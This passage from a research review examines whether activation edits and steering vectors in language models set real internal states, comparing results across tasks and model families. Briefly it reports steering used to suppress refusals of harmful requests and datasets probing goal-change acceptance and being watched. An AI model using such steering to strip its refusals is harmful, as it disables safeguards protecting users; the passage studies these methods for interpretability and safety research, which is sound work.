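This is good evidence that the model computes from the edited value. Shih and colleagues also traced how the value reaches the next answer. In Q8, cutting one attention connection in layer 22, from the hidden-bit token to the place where the model outputs the next hidden bit, removed 94% of the selectivity. In D8, the same connection accounted for only 24%, and a set of four connections accounted for 69%. The stored value takes up few dimensions in both groups, so editing one dimension is enough in Q8 and editing two is enough in D8.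 A one-dimensional edit fails in D8 because the direction along which the activations differ most isn't the one the model uses. Relying on that edit would have made a well-represented state look absent.

The results were weaker when Qwen wrote the record of states itself. Shih and colleagues kept only the runs that were correct up to the edit, 46% in Q8 and 77% in D8. Agreement was 0.66 in Q8, below the pass mark of 0.70 they had set in advance, and 0.90 in D8. The final answer followed the edited state in 72% of these runs in Q8 and 85% in D8. But this doesn't show that the internal edit lasted, because once the model has written down a next state based on the edit, it can work out the later ones from its own text.

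### The same moves with different training

Shih and colleagues compared three versions of each model to find out where the editable state comes from. The base version was not trained on the task. The final-answer and running-state versions were trained on the same moves and final states, but the running-state version also had to write every state in between.

A probe reads the current hidden bit perfectly in all three versions, as expected, since the bit is the letter at that token. Probing for the *next* hidden bit is more informative because the model has to compute it.

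| Measure | Base | Final answer only | Running state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe accuracy for next bit, Qwen, Q8 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.97 |
| Probe accuracy for next bit, Qwen, D8 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| Agreement after edit, Mistral, Q8 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.93 |
| Agreement after edit, Mistral, D8 | 0.54 | 0.44 | 0.94 |

In Qwen, too, agreement with the edited state stayed at chance for the base and final-answer versions. Chance is 0.5 because a model that can't compute the next bit guesses, and half of its guesses fit the edited state. The control edits scored only 0.02 because the running-state model can compute the next bit, and under a control edit it still does so from the original state.

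Training on the written states therefore produced a value that the model uses, even though the moves and final answers were the same across versions. It also taught the model the update rule and trained it to continue a list of states. The final-answer version was not trained on that format, so it may have failed partly because the test was unfamiliar. Comparing the versions helps separate poor representation from task difficulty, but they differ in more than how well the state is represented.

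### Function vectors

Shih and colleagues then asked whether function vectors work in the same way as the subspace edit. In the Q8 model, a function vector produced the target next state on 64% of new examples, not far below the subspace edit's 80%. Similar success rates do not establish that the two edits set the same state, and the edits themselves were quite different. The function vector's edit was 2.2 times as large, had a cosine similarity of only 0.25 with the subspace edit (1 would mean the same direction), and had at most 13% of its squared length in the subspace that holds the hidden bit. Later layers could still produce the same state from both edits, since these figures describe only the layer where the edits were made.

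For ordinary language tasks, such as putting verbs into the past tense, there is no known update rule to test an edited state against. Shih and colleagues test a weaker idea they call the correspondence hypothesis, which is that a successful function vector recreates the activation the model naturally produces when it performs the task. If so, copying in that natural activation should make the model perform the task. The function vector should also do this when shrunk to the size of the natural difference between the activations for a prompt with shuffled examples and a prompt with correct ones.

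Neither prediction held. The table gives the effects of edits at the last token in a single layer, normalised so that 1 is the effect of replacing the last token's activation at that layer and all later layers. The task was present-to-past conversion for Qwen2.5-7B and English-to-Spanish translation for Llama-3.1-8B.

| Edit | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Natural activation from the correct prompt | 0.014 | −0.015 |
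| Function vector | 0.544 | 0.824 |
| Function vector, shrunk to natural size | 0.007 | 0.017 |
| Natural change for that prompt, enlarged | 0.612 | −0.101 |
| Average natural change, enlarged | 0.613 | 0.085 |
| Function vector for another task, same size | 0.665 | −0.028 |
| Random direction, same size | 0.175 | −0.316 |

Full-size edits are 77 times the median natural change in Qwen and 26 times in Llama. At this size, the function vector works far better in Llama than any of the alternative directions. In Qwen, the vector for the wrong task does about as well as the right one, although a random direction does worse. So the steering is specific to the task in Llama but not in Qwen, and even the Llama result doesn't show that the steering sets a state.

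Two follow-up experiments tested for signs of a state. The residual stream carries an added vector forward, so subtracting the vector a few layers later leaves only what the layers in between have computed from it. If those layers had used the vector to set up the task, the effect should survive the subtraction. Across 14 combinations of model and vector, the task-specific effect disappeared unless the subtraction came late in the network, at blocks 22 to 24 in Qwen or 18 to 25 in Llama.

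The other experiment gave the two possible answers arbitrary labels, then swapped which label was correct. Without steering, Qwen followed the labelling on 93% of pairs and Llama on 70%. Swapping the labels didn't reverse the effect of steering, and part of the effect stayed attached to the same literal label, so the vector isn't a general signal for "the correct answer" either.

In these experiments, Shih and colleagues tested each model on one task and at one layer, both chosen because steering worked well there. The model, task, layer and steering strength all differ between the two columns of the table, so the difference in specificity may be unrelated to the model family.

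The near-zero effect of the natural activation rules out only a task state that sits entirely in that one activation. Later layers can still read the worked examples earlier in the prompt, which are still shuffled. The reference patch doesn't show where the state is, because it includes the last layer, where the activation already determines the next token.

### Different vectors with the same effect

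Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, give a mathematical reason not to infer a state from successful steering. For small edits, the output changes roughly in proportion to the added vector:

new logits ≈ old logits + strength × J × steering vector

The matrix J records how much each logit responds to each number in the activation. If J × w = 0 for some nonzero vector w, then adding any multiple of w to the steering vector doesn't change the output, so infinitely many steering vectors have the same effect. A researcher who sees only the output can't tell which of them matches the model's own representation.

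They tested this with five traits, such as politeness and sentiment, in a Llama and a Qwen model. Adding a random vector at right angles to the steering vector changed the trait scores by an average of 0.12 to 0.13 standard deviations, and effects below 0.2 are usually considered negligible. In the most striking case, two steering vectors for sentiment pointed in largely opposite directions (cosine −0.54), but their scores differed by only 0.19. Two vectors that both had little effect would also pass this test.

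Their measurements of the logits are less favourable. When the extra vector was as long as the steering vector, it changed the logits 54% to 105% as much as steering did. The outputs clearly differed, even though a classifier scored them similarly for politeness.

Venkatesh and Kurapath point out that replacing the steering vector with a random one changed the logits more than adding an extra vector did. But the replacement also moves the activation about 1.4 times as far. Even if every direction affected the output equally, adding the extra vector would change the logits only about 0.71 times as much as the replacement. The measured ratios were 0.67 to 0.73 in Qwen and 0.47 to 0.68 in Llama, so only the Llama results suggest that the output is less sensitive to the extra vector. The algebra holds wherever a direction has no effect on the later layers, but the experiments don't show that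 most directions are like that.

A direction that doesn't affect the model's current answer may affect its answer after another operation. In *Hidden APIs in Language Models*, Ma, Luo and colleagues (2026) therefore compare internal states by how the model responds to later operations, without deciding beforehand what the states represent. They choose these operations only after the model has formed its state, and treat two states as equivalent if they lead to the same responses. In a blind test on 16 models with known internal arrangements, the method identified the right type of arrangement in 14. Unlike Shih and colleagues' test, the method doesn't need a known update rule, but its conclusions apply only to the operations tried.

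### Whether there is a running state to edit

The running-state models write each state as text, so a researcher can easily tell which token to edit. Without that text, a model may have no up-to-date state to change.

In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied prompts that list the contents of seven boxes and then describe objects being put in, removed or moved. Each prompt ends with a question about what one box contains. They trained two kinds of linear probe on the last token in CodeLlama-13B. The first kind predicts which box holds a given object, and the second predicts only whether the object is in the box the question is about. For objects mentioned in the prompt, the first kind's accuracy stayed below 0.3 (chance is about 0.12), while the second's came close to 0.9 (chance is 0.5).

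This suggests that the model gathers information about one box when the question arrives and doesn't keep a record of all seven. It also doesn't seem to replay the changes layer by layer. If it did, probes would find the box's earlier contents in earlier layers, and they didn't. A linear probe can miss a state, as the "black" and "white" labels in Othello showed, and a record spread over many tokens would also be hard to find. Tang and colleagues did check several other tokens, including the end of the last instruction, but the results were no better.

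Their edits show that the model instead relies on a kind of "removed" tag. When the prompt removes a jar from Box 2, the activation at the word "jar" carries this tag, and erasing it makes the model list the jar again. A probe can read the removal more accurately from the activation at the box number, but erasing it there has no effect. The tag marks only the object, not the box, so it suppresses the jar in every box.

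From this, Tang and colleagues predicted mistakes that the original test set couldn't reveal. If the prompt removes a hat from Box 0 when the hat is in Box 3, the model should wrongly omit the hat from Box 3. CodeLlama-13B did so in 84% of cases and Llama-3.1-70B in 49%. Erasing the tag brought the hat back in 66% and 59% of those failures, respectively. When the prompt removed an object and later put it back, CodeLlama still left it out 62% of the time, and erasing the tag fixed only 24% of these errors. In this case the model also has to get the order of the two instructions right, which the tag doesn't control.

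*Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026) found a similar obstacle for beliefs that a model forms from several pieces of evidence. Changing a belief at one token and one layer did not affect the model's recommendations, but an edit across many tokens and layers did. One explanation the paper offers, which is speculative, is that the local edit fails because the model combines all the evidence at once and never stores the intermediate beliefs.

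### Models that track a coarser state

A model may also keep a less detailed running state than the researcher assumes. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?*, trained small transformers to report the state after every step of 100-step sequences, for groups including Q8 and the one that Shih and colleagues call D8. Beyond an initial stretch, the transformers got the visible coordinate right more than 99.9% of the time but the hidden bit right only 50% of the time, which is chance. Editing the hidden bit at that point would fail because the model no longer tracks it.

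Zhang and Li also studied recurrent networks, an older design that passes a single state from one token to the next. The networks had to track five objects through a series of rearrangements, with 60 possible arrangements. Partway through training, they could track where two of the objects were but not how the other three were arranged. Three arrangements fit each pair of positions, so the networks distinguished 20 groups of three arrangements.

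Zhang and Li then copied part of the state, either three or seven dimensions, from one sequence into another and let the network continue with the recipient's inputs. Over the next 50 steps, 90.0% to 99.9% of predictions fell in the class that follows from the donor's state. Swapping the remaining dimensions left the recipient's class unchanged on 89.1% to 99.9% of predictions. A fair test has to score the variable that the model tracks, which here is the class. If they had counted only exactly correct arrangements, the edit would have succeeded about a third of the time, because the network was guessing among three.

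### Swapping states in looped transformers

A looped transformer runs the same few layers many times, so it can update a state once per pass. Liang, Jin and Pan (2026), in *Beyond the Training Horizon*, trained small three-layer models to follow chains of relations through a network of entities. Given a starting entity and a list of relations, the model has to name the entity at the end of the chain.

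One model design keeps the current entity at the token where the model will give its answer. Liang and colleagues replaced the activation at that token with one from another example, the donor, and left the relations in the original example, the recipient, unchanged. If this activation supplies the current entity, the model should apply the recipient's next relation to the donor's entity. It did so in 100% of cases at the fifth relation, 93.8% at the eleventh and 95.2% at the fourteenth, even though its training chains had no more than eleven relations. It never continued from the recipient's own entity. As in Shih and colleagues' donor test, the model used the recipient's operation.

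Another design moves the current entity along the list of relations. Replacing the activation at the fifth relation changed the sixth entity as predicted in 90.6% of examples and the final answer in 73.4%. The donor had the same relations as the recipient, but its activation couldn't have contained the final answer, because the fifth position can't attend to later relations.

The swap itself caused some damage. In a related test at the thirteenth entity, the probability of the original entity was 0.745 without an edit and 0.038 after a swap that changed the entity. When the donor had a different history but the same entity, the probability was 0.344, although a swap that caused no damage would have left it at 0.745.

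Timing mattered too. When Liang and colleagues took an entity that the model had just computed and moved it to a later position, the model gave the correct next entity a probability of 0.650. After five more passes, the entity was still readable 96.9% of the time, but the model could hardly use it, and the probability fell to 0.038. Adding a fixed direction to the old activation raised the probability to 0.698.

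*Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) reports similar timing in models that carry out intermediate steps as activations instead of written words. Swapping in the donor's activation at the first of these steps produced the donor's answer in 90.1% of cases, but swapping it in at the fifth step did so in only 0.5%. Because the donor and recipient shared their last input, this swap alone can't show whether the model applied that input to the donor's state or copied the donor's answer. Both would give the same result.

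### Pointers in place of values

Even when a model computes an answer only after the question appears, it may use intermediate variables that a researcher can edit. In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) studied short stories in which two characters each fill a container with a drink, and the model must say what one of them believes a container holds. They found a mechanism they call a lookback. The model stores a reference, called an address, next to the drink in the story. When the question is asked, the model forms a matching reference, called a pointer, at the last token. Attention uses the match to retrieve the drink.

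In a simplified version of their example, Bob fills a bottle with beer, then Carla fills a cup with coffee, and the question is about Carla's cup. The donor story reverses the order and changes the drinks, so Carla's cup comes first and contains tea. In Llama-3-70B, copying the last token's activation from the donor story into the original after layer 56 changes the answer from "coffee" to "tea", because by then the activation represents the drink itself. Copying it at layers between 34 and 52 changes the answer to "beer".

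Without the edit, the model did not answer "beer" for either story. At those layers, the donor's activation contains a pointer to the first drink in the story, and the model uses it to retrieve the first drink in the *recipient's* story. If the edit had simply pushed the output towards the donor's answer, the model would have answered "tea", so this is unusually clear evidence that the edit changed something the model goes on to use. The stories have only two characters and two drinks, and Prakash and colleagues tested 80 examples that the model already answered correctly.

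This is compatible with the box experiments. The containers in these stories never change after a character fills them, so the model doesn't need to update anything. Tang and colleagues found that the model uses much the same mechanism for instructions to put an object in a box, while removal depends on the cruder tag. In both cases the model stores pieces of information where they occur and combines them once the question appears. The middle of the story doesn't contain a finished answer, but a researcher can still edit the references the model will use to find one.

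Such an edit may need to change two places at once. When a story states that one character can see the other, the model uses another lookback to work out what the first character knows. Between layers 24 and 31, replacing the activations only at that statement or only at the question and answer tokens has no effect, because either edit leaves a pointer that doesn't match its address. Replacing both changes the answer, so someone who tested each place separately would wrongly conclude that neither matters.

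## How the effect varies across model families

Most of the experiments described so far used one to three models, and an edit that works in one model family may do nothing in another. A family is a series of models from the same developer with similar design and training, such as Llama or Qwen. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested three published methods on up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters. The studies that introduced these methods had each used only a handful of models.

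### DoLa

DoLa compares a model's layers to make its answers more factual. It doesn't edit activations, but it relies on an assumption about them. At each token, it applies the logit lens to a set of earlier layers and picks the one whose predictions differ most from the final layer's. It then favours tokens whose probability has grown most since that layer:

new score = log(probability at the final layer / probability at the earlier layer)

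The method excludes tokens to which the final layer assigns very low probability. It assumes that factual knowledge builds up gradually across layers, so a true answer gains more than a plausible false one.

Da Silva and colleagues tested DoLa on ten models with two benchmarks, TruthfulQA and FACTOR. TruthfulQA's questions are easy to answer with a common misconception, and in FACTOR the model must identify the true continuation of a news text. The table gives accuracy in percent at the best settings the researchers found.

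| Model | TruthfulQA, without → with DoLa | FACTOR, without → with DoLa |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 7B | 26 → 32 | 58 → 63 |
| Llama 2 7B | 29 → 29 | 72 → 73 |
| Llama 2 70B | 37 → 34 | 83 → 82 |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 → 32 | 76 → 76 |
| Llama 3 70B | 35 → 35 | 85 → 86 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 23 → 26 | 51 → 48 |
| Mistral 7B | 32 → 32 | 76 → 76 |
| OLMo 7B | 25 → 25 | 67 → 67 |
| Qwen 2 7B | 39 → 37 | 69 → 68 |
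| Qwen 2 72B | 44 → 39 | 82 → 82 |

On TruthfulQA, two models improved, five stayed level and three got worse. Only Llama 1 improved clearly on both tests, and it was the only family tested in the original study. Small differences in the table are unreliable. For example, an appendix lists Qwen 2 7B's baseline as 35.5, which would turn its two-point loss into a two-point gain.

Part of the gain first reported for DoLa came from a scoring error. The original study added up DoLa's scores over an answer's tokens without converting them to probabilities, and because the scores were positive, longer answers scored higher. On a version of TruthfulQA with several correct answers, Llama 1 scored 0.41 without DoLa, 0.64 with DoLa and the original scoring, and 0.52 with DoLa and the corrected scoring. Adding a constant to the unmodified model's logits, without comparing any layers, raised its score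 to 0.62 under the original scoring.

DoLa may have failed elsewhere because, in most of the models, the logit lens showed the probabilities of true and false answers staying low and then rising sharply at the same layer. Comparing the final layer with earlier ones could therefore hardly separate true answers from false ones. Da Silva and colleagues conclude that the assumption of gradual build-up is wrong, but the logit lens can miss a fact that earlier layers represent in another form.

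### Function vectors and task vectors

The other two methods are meant to replace the worked examples in a prompt. A function vector is the sum of the average outputs of selected attention heads, and the researcher adds it to the residual stream at one layer. This assumes that a few heads encode the task. A task vector is the whole activation at one layer of a prompt with examples, and the researcher uses it to replace the activation in a prompt without them, as in activation patching. This assumes that a single activation encodes the task.

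Da Silva and colleagues used 11 tasks, including antonyms, past tenses, capital cities and translation. They divided each edited model's accuracy without examples by the same model's accuracy with five examples. The table shows how many model-task pairs reached a given fraction of the five-example accuracy.

| Method | At least 50% | At least 75% | At least 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function vector, default settings | 47% | 37% | 20% | 12% |
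| Function vector, after search | 76% | 68% | 52% | 28% |
| Task vector | 69% | 54% | 35% | 16% |

All three rows use the best layer for each pair. The search also covers eight strengths and eight numbers of heads, or 2,048 combinations in a 32-layer model. Even with this search, 24% of pairs reached less than half the five-example accuracy.

These figures probably overstate how well function vectors work, because Da Silva and colleagues chose the best combination on the same 50 word pairs they used for scoring. They also didn't subtract the unedited model's accuracy. A model that gets 40% right without examples and 80% with five would reach the 50% mark without any editing.

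The number of heads needed differed greatly between models. On capital cities, GPT-J came close to its best score with a function vector built from 2 of its 448 heads. Mistral 7B v0.3 needed 128 of its 1,024 heads before the vector had much effect, and its score kept improving up to 512 heads. The Mistral result is hard to reconcile with the idea that a few heads carry the task. Translation out of English also needed more heads than the other tasks, and many models did badly on it.

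Task vectors worked on every task in GPT-J but failed on many in Qwen 2 7B. They worked reasonably well in all seven tested models with at least 13 billion parameters. Function vectors showed no such pattern with model size and worked especially poorly in the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2.

The partial success of task vectors is compatible with the near-zero effects that Shih and colleagues found when they copied a whole activation, because the experiments differed. Shih and colleagues used prompts with shuffled examples and tried one layer, while Da Silva and colleagues used prompts without examples and tried every layer.

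### Safety behaviours in three families

Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026), in *SteeringSafety*, a benchmark first released in 2025 as SteeringControl, compared five steering methods on Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. They tried to suppress refusals of harmful requests, reduce hallucination and reduce social bias. For each model, they chose the layer and strength on validation data, then calculated

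effectiveness = (score after steering − score before) / (1 − score before)

Effectiveness is the fraction of the gap between the unsteered score and a perfect score that steering closes. Side effects are the typical change in behaviours that steering was not meant to affect. The table shows the method with the highest ratio of effectiveness to side effects.

| Target | Gemma | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
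| Refusal | ACE, 5.96 | ACE, 7.91 | ACE, 9.68 |
| Hallucination | CAA, 0.04 | PCA, 1.76 | ACE, 1.20 |
| Bias | LAT, 7.05 | DIM, 5.61 | LAT, 8.37 |

The same method was best for refusal in every model family, but the best method for hallucination was different in each. ACE and DIM remove or reset the part of an activation that lies along a chosen direction, while the other three methods add a direction. No method covered 20% of the distance on bias, so a high ratio doesn't mean a strong effect.

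The effect of steering on hallucination varied most across families. Steering hardly reduced unsupported factual claims in Gemma or Qwen, while in Llama two methods improved accuracy by roughly 50% over its baseline. Model size is unlikely to explain all of these differences, because the ranking of methods was stable across Qwen models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. Siu and colleagues didn't run the same check on Gemma or Llama.

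The rule for choosing settings also affected the results. The standard procedure discards any setting that changes the model's predictions on ordinary prompts too much. Under this rule, DIM made hallucination slightly worse in Gemma. When Siu and colleagues dropped the rule and applied the edit only to prompts that resembled the target ones, DIM reduced Gemma's hallucinations by 54.5% on one set of questions, so Gemma was easier to steer than it had appeared under the standard procedure, at least on those questions.

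Differences in how models format their answers can also look like differences in steering. Steering to reduce hallucination moved Gemma's political answers to the left and Llama's to the right. But Siu and colleagues left Llama out of this measure in the 2025 version of the benchmark because it often gave neither of the permitted answers. A shift in Llama's results could therefore reflect the form of its answers more than their content.

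### One score, several effects

Yuan and Vlachos (2026), in *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, found a case where steering gave four models the same perfect score for different reasons. The models had to judge whether one statement follows from another (entailment) or contradicts it. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct almost always answered "entailment", even when asked whether "Alice is married to Alice" follows from "Alice is married to Bob".

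Yuan and Vlachos trained probes to predict whether the model's answer would be right. For the late-layer figures, they trained the probes on early layers and tested them on late ones.

| Model | Probe error, early layers | Probe error, late layers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.75% | 86.1% |
| Gemma-4-E4B-It | 3.2% | 86.3% |
| Qwen-3.5-9B-Instruct | 33.7% | 58.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen3-8B | 97.3% | similarly high |

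These numbers can't be used to rank the families by how well they represent the state. If a two-way probe is wrong 86% of the time, reversing its answers makes it right 86% of the time, so the late layers still contain information but encode it differently. The early figures are ambiguous too. Llama is right on nearly all entailments and wrong on all contradictions, so a probe could predict its success just by recognising the type of question.

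For steering, Yuan and Vlachos subtracted the average activation on failures from the average on successes and added the result at a late layer. When they applied it only to contradictions, all four models scored 100%, although they tested Gemma on just 256 examples. The effects elsewhere were very different:

- In Llama, applying the vector to entailments lowered accuracy from 99.6% to 40.4%, because the model now answered "contradiction" to most of them.
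- In Qwen, accuracy on entailments rose from 45.2% to 74.2%. Yuan and Vlachos explain this as a push towards "entailment", which is hard to square with the perfect score on contradictions.
- DeepSeek had rarely given an answer in the required format, and the vector made it do so. Its accuracy on two other reasoning tests rose from 0% to 100%, but Yuan and Vlachos attribute this to the format and not to better reasoning.

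In Llama, there is good evidence that steering works by pushing the output toward the desired label. Directly raising that label's logit gave the same results as steering, and steering only at the label token was enough to produce them. Steering only while the model wrote out its reasoning had no effect.

It is less clear whether a weaker intervention would have avoided damaging the entailments. Yuan and Vlachos used a strength of 1.5 throughout and published a test of other strengths only for Llama. They write that no strength fixed the contradictions without damaging the entailments, but their table shows perfect accuracy at strengths from 0.25 to 1.

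Transferring Llama's vector to Qwen through a fitted linear map raised Qwen's accuracy from 6.2% to 96.6%. A random map had no effect. The two models evidently encode the output labels in related ways, but this doesn't show that they represent the logical relation similarly.

### Transfer between related models

Transfer is easier to test within a family because related models often have activations of the same size. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a steering vector for every layer, rewarding correct answers to mathematics problems. They then transferred the vectors between base models, instruction-tuned models and models specialised in mathematics. They measured the effect as a normalised gain, where 1 means the transferred vectors helped as much as vectors trained on the receiving model.

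The median normalised gain across the 14 transfers was 0.34. The table shows five results, including one pair of models tested with two prompt formats.

| Transfer | Score without vectors | With borrowed vectors | With own vectors | Normalised gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, base to instruct | 13.4 | 23.2 | 23.8 | 0.94 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, math to base | 12.0 | 30.0 | 36.4 | 0.74 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, math to instruct | 35.8 | 34.8 | 38.9 | −0.34 |
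| Llama-3.1-8B, base to instruct, base model's prompt format | 3.3 | 17.0 | 21.8 | 0.74 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base to instruct, other prompt format | 11.8 | 11.7 | 26.1 | −0.01 |

The Llama result disappears when the prompt format changes, so the transferred vectors may have helped the model handle an unfamiliar format more than they helped it do mathematics. In Qwen, the transferred vectors lower the score by only one point, which looks large because the recipient model's own vectors raise it by only three.

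A successful transfer also doesn't show that two models share a way of reasoning. When Sinii and colleagues trained a vector for Qwen2.5-Math-7B's last layer alone, it mainly made the model start its answer with "To". Adding that word to the prompt produced about 75% of the vector's gain. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the corresponding word was "Step" and the last-layer vector had a weaker effect. The two models differ in training as well as family, since one specialises in mathematics and the other is a general assistant.

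### What could cause the differences

Tuning a method on one family explains some of the variation. The default numbers of heads for function vectors came from earlier work in which GPT-J needed only about ten. Searching over heads and strengths for each model raised the share of pairs reaching 90% of five-example accuracy from 20% to 52%. Some of that increase comes from choosing settings on the test data, and the experiment doesn't show how much. Poor tuning is a less convincing explanation for DoLa, because a search over layers and thresholds did not help consistently.

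Differences in activation norm (length) are a plausible cause of this variation, but none of these studies isolates their effect. Adding a vector of length 1.5 changes an activation of length 5 proportionally far more than one of length 100. Da Silva and colleagues found that the most effective range of strengths tended to differ between models, but they didn't express strength as a fraction of activation length. Doing so would show whether the ranges coincide. Differences in norm may also have contributed to the contrast Shih and colleagues found between Qwen and Llama.

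Differences in the depth at which a variable appears may also explain some of the variation. The best layer for function vectors and task vectors varied widely between models, so an edit at a fixed layer would miss it in many of them. Yuan and Vlachos chose a layer about 80% of the way through each model, which gives a fair comparison only if all four models compute the answer at the same relative depth. But Da Silva and colleagues tried every layer and some models still didn't respond, so a badly chosen layer can't explain all the failures. Those models might need edits at several layers, as Othello-GPT did. The studies compare layers by how well the edit works, without first establishing where each model computes the variable.

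The evidence on instruction tuning is better, because Da Silva and colleagues compared base models with later versions of the same models. Function vectors worked better on average in the later versions, especially where the base model had done badly, while task vectors usually worked the same or worse. Further training therefore doesn't make a model easier or harder to edit in general. The comparison can't separate the effects of instruction tuning from those of other training the later versions received.

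Differences in tokenisation might contribute to the poor results for translation out of English, though this is still a guess. Da Silva and colleagues took the single most probable token as the model's answer. If one family stores a Spanish word as one token and another splits it into three, the edit has to produce the whole word in the first family but only a fragment in the second. The researchers found no pattern with vocabulary size, which ranged from about 32,000 to 256,000 tokens, but that doesn't test how each model splits the particular answers. A simple test would compare only words that are single tokens in every model.

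Da Silva and colleagues also looked at the number of layers and heads, the type of attention and other design features, and found no clear pattern. In OLMo, whose developers release intermediate versions, the sudden late rise that makes DoLa ineffective was already present after 100 billion tokens, long before the second stage of pretraining that they had suspected of causing it. They also suggested that the amount and quality of training data matter, but did not test this.

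### What a fair comparison needs

To compare models fairly, researchers need to choose the layer and strength separately for each one, on examples that they don't use for the final score, as Siu and colleagues did. They should also try a similar number of settings on each model, since trying 2,000 on one and 20 on another favours the first. If the best setting is at the edge of the range, they need to search beyond it.

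Comparing families then requires a common scale for the effects. Suppose a model gets 40% right without an edit, 60% with it and 80% with five worked examples. Da Silva and colleagues' measure gives 60/80 = 0.75. Siu and colleagues' measure gives (60 − 40)/(100 − 40) = 0.33. The normalised effect, with five examples as the reference intervention, is (60 − 40)/(80 − 40) = 0.5. The normalised effect is the most useful for comparing families because it subtracts the model's score without the edit and doesn't assume that the model could reach 100%. It becomes unstable when the reference score is close to the unedited score, as in the Qwen transfer with only three points to gain, so studies should report the raw scores as well.

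Researchers should also apply the edit to questions the model already answers correctly and count unreadable answers separately from wrong ones. These checks exposed the switched labels in Llama and the format change in DeepSeek.

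## How the effect varies across tasks and single inputs

How easily a model can be steered varies from task to task. Within a task, the same vector can have the intended effect on some questions and the opposite effect on others. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, were the first to measure this variation on individual inputs across many tasks.

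They used 40 datasets, most of them from a collection of questions that a language model wrote to test how AI models behave. One dataset asks whether the model prefers short-term rewards, and another asks whether it would accept a change to its goals. Each question has two possible answers, labelled A and B, and one of them shows the behaviour. Tan and colleagues took the usual difference between means at the answer letter, added it at the last token with seven multipliers from −1.5 to 1.5 and recorded the margin between the two letters each time. Steerability is the slope of the straight line that best fits those margins:

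margin ≈ constant + steerability × multiplier

For example, if the margin is −1 at a multiplier of −1, 0.5 without steering and 2 at a multiplier of 1, the steerability is 1.5, because the margin rises by 1.5 each time the multiplier increases by 1. The slope measures the response to the vector separately from the model's initial preference. Later work such as *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) uses the same definition.

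### How much depends on the dataset

Tan and colleagues found that datasets that were easy to steer in Llama-2-7b-Chat tended to be easy to steer in Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat too, with a rank correlation of 0.77 (1 would mean exactly the same order). The correlation was 0.59 when the test prompts contained instructions, such as "You believe you are being watched by humans," that were not in the prompts used to make the steering vector.

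The two models differ in size, design and training data, so much of what they share here probably comes from the datasets. The correlation of 0.77 means that the two rankings share roughly 60% of their variation (0.77² ≈ 0.59), and the rest is specific to one model or is noise. Model families can still differ greatly, because a rank correlation ignores the overall level. If every slope in Qwen were a third of the corresponding slope in Llama, the correlation would be 1.

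A dataset determines both the behaviour and the examples that go into the vector, so a low score in both models has several possible causes. Perhaps neither model represents the behaviour along a single direction, what is treated as one behaviour may be several, or the examples may be poor. Tan and colleagues don't determine which of these is responsible, but they did check whether they had used the wrong layer. They searched all the layers again for the hardest datasets, and the best layer had not changed for almost all of them.

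The spread of steerability within a dataset was less strongly correlated between the models than average steerability was, at only 0.47. How consistently a vector works therefore seems to depend more on the model than its average effect does. However, a spread is harder to estimate than an average, which would also lower the correlation.

### Inputs that move the wrong way

For some inputs the slope was negative, so adding the vector made the behaviour less likely. Tan and colleagues call these inputs anti-steerable, and in several datasets almost half of the inputs were anti-steerable. In datasets with low steerability, the inputs often split into two clusters, sometimes with one below zero. The average slope then falls between the clusters and describes few of the inputs.

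The answer format is part of the cause. Tan and colleagues balanced the data so that A and B showed the behaviour equally often, but some datasets were still much easier to steer when the target answer was A, and others when it was B. Whether the target was "Yes" or "No" also mattered. These two factors explained much of the variation between inputs in some datasets, while in others most of it remained unexplained. Correcting for a model's general preference for one letter would not help, because the letter affects how far steering moves the margin, regardless of where the margin starts. A negative slope on a single question is therefore weak evidence that the model represents the behaviour badly.

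Becker, Chu and Lao (2026), in *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference*, tested ten datasets from the same collection and report that steering at ordinary strengths hardly moves the margin on about a quarter of prompts. They call these prompts "anti-steerable", a term Tan and colleagues use for prompts on which the margin moves the wrong way. A multiplier of 8 shifted the margin on almost every prompt, but the model's text often became incoherent or went off topic.

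Their detailed results look worse than the headline figure. When they steered each dataset with the vector for its own behaviour, the margin moved in the intended direction on 40% to 68% of prompts, where chance would give 50%. On at least nine of the ten datasets, a vector for a different behaviour did better. The best vector for each dataset was right on 74% of prompts on average, leaving about a quarter wrong, which fits the estimate. But choosing the best vector after seeing the scores makes steering look more reliable than it is. A vector that works best on a different behaviour's dataset is probably not setting the state the researchers intended.

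### What a mean hides

Suppose two edits each have a mean effect of +1 on ten prompts, all of which start with a margin of −2.

| Invented example | Edit 1 | Edit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Change in margin | +1 on all ten prompts | +3 on six prompts, −2 on four |
| Mean change | +1 | +1 |
| Prompts that move the wrong way | 0 | 4 |
| Prompts on which the answer flips | 0 | 6 |

Both edits are weak on average. The first is weak on every prompt, while the second is strong on most prompts and harmful on the rest. A stronger version of the first edit might therefore work well, but strengthening the second would probably do more damage on four of the prompts.

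Studies should therefore report the median, the spread and the share of inputs that move the wrong way, preferably with a plot of all the individual changes. They should compare that share with the share for random vectors, which would also lower about half the margins slightly. When answers are either right or wrong, studies should report how many the edit corrected and how many it made wrong. Splitting the results by incidental features, such as the letter of the target answer, would reveal the bias that Tan and colleagues found.

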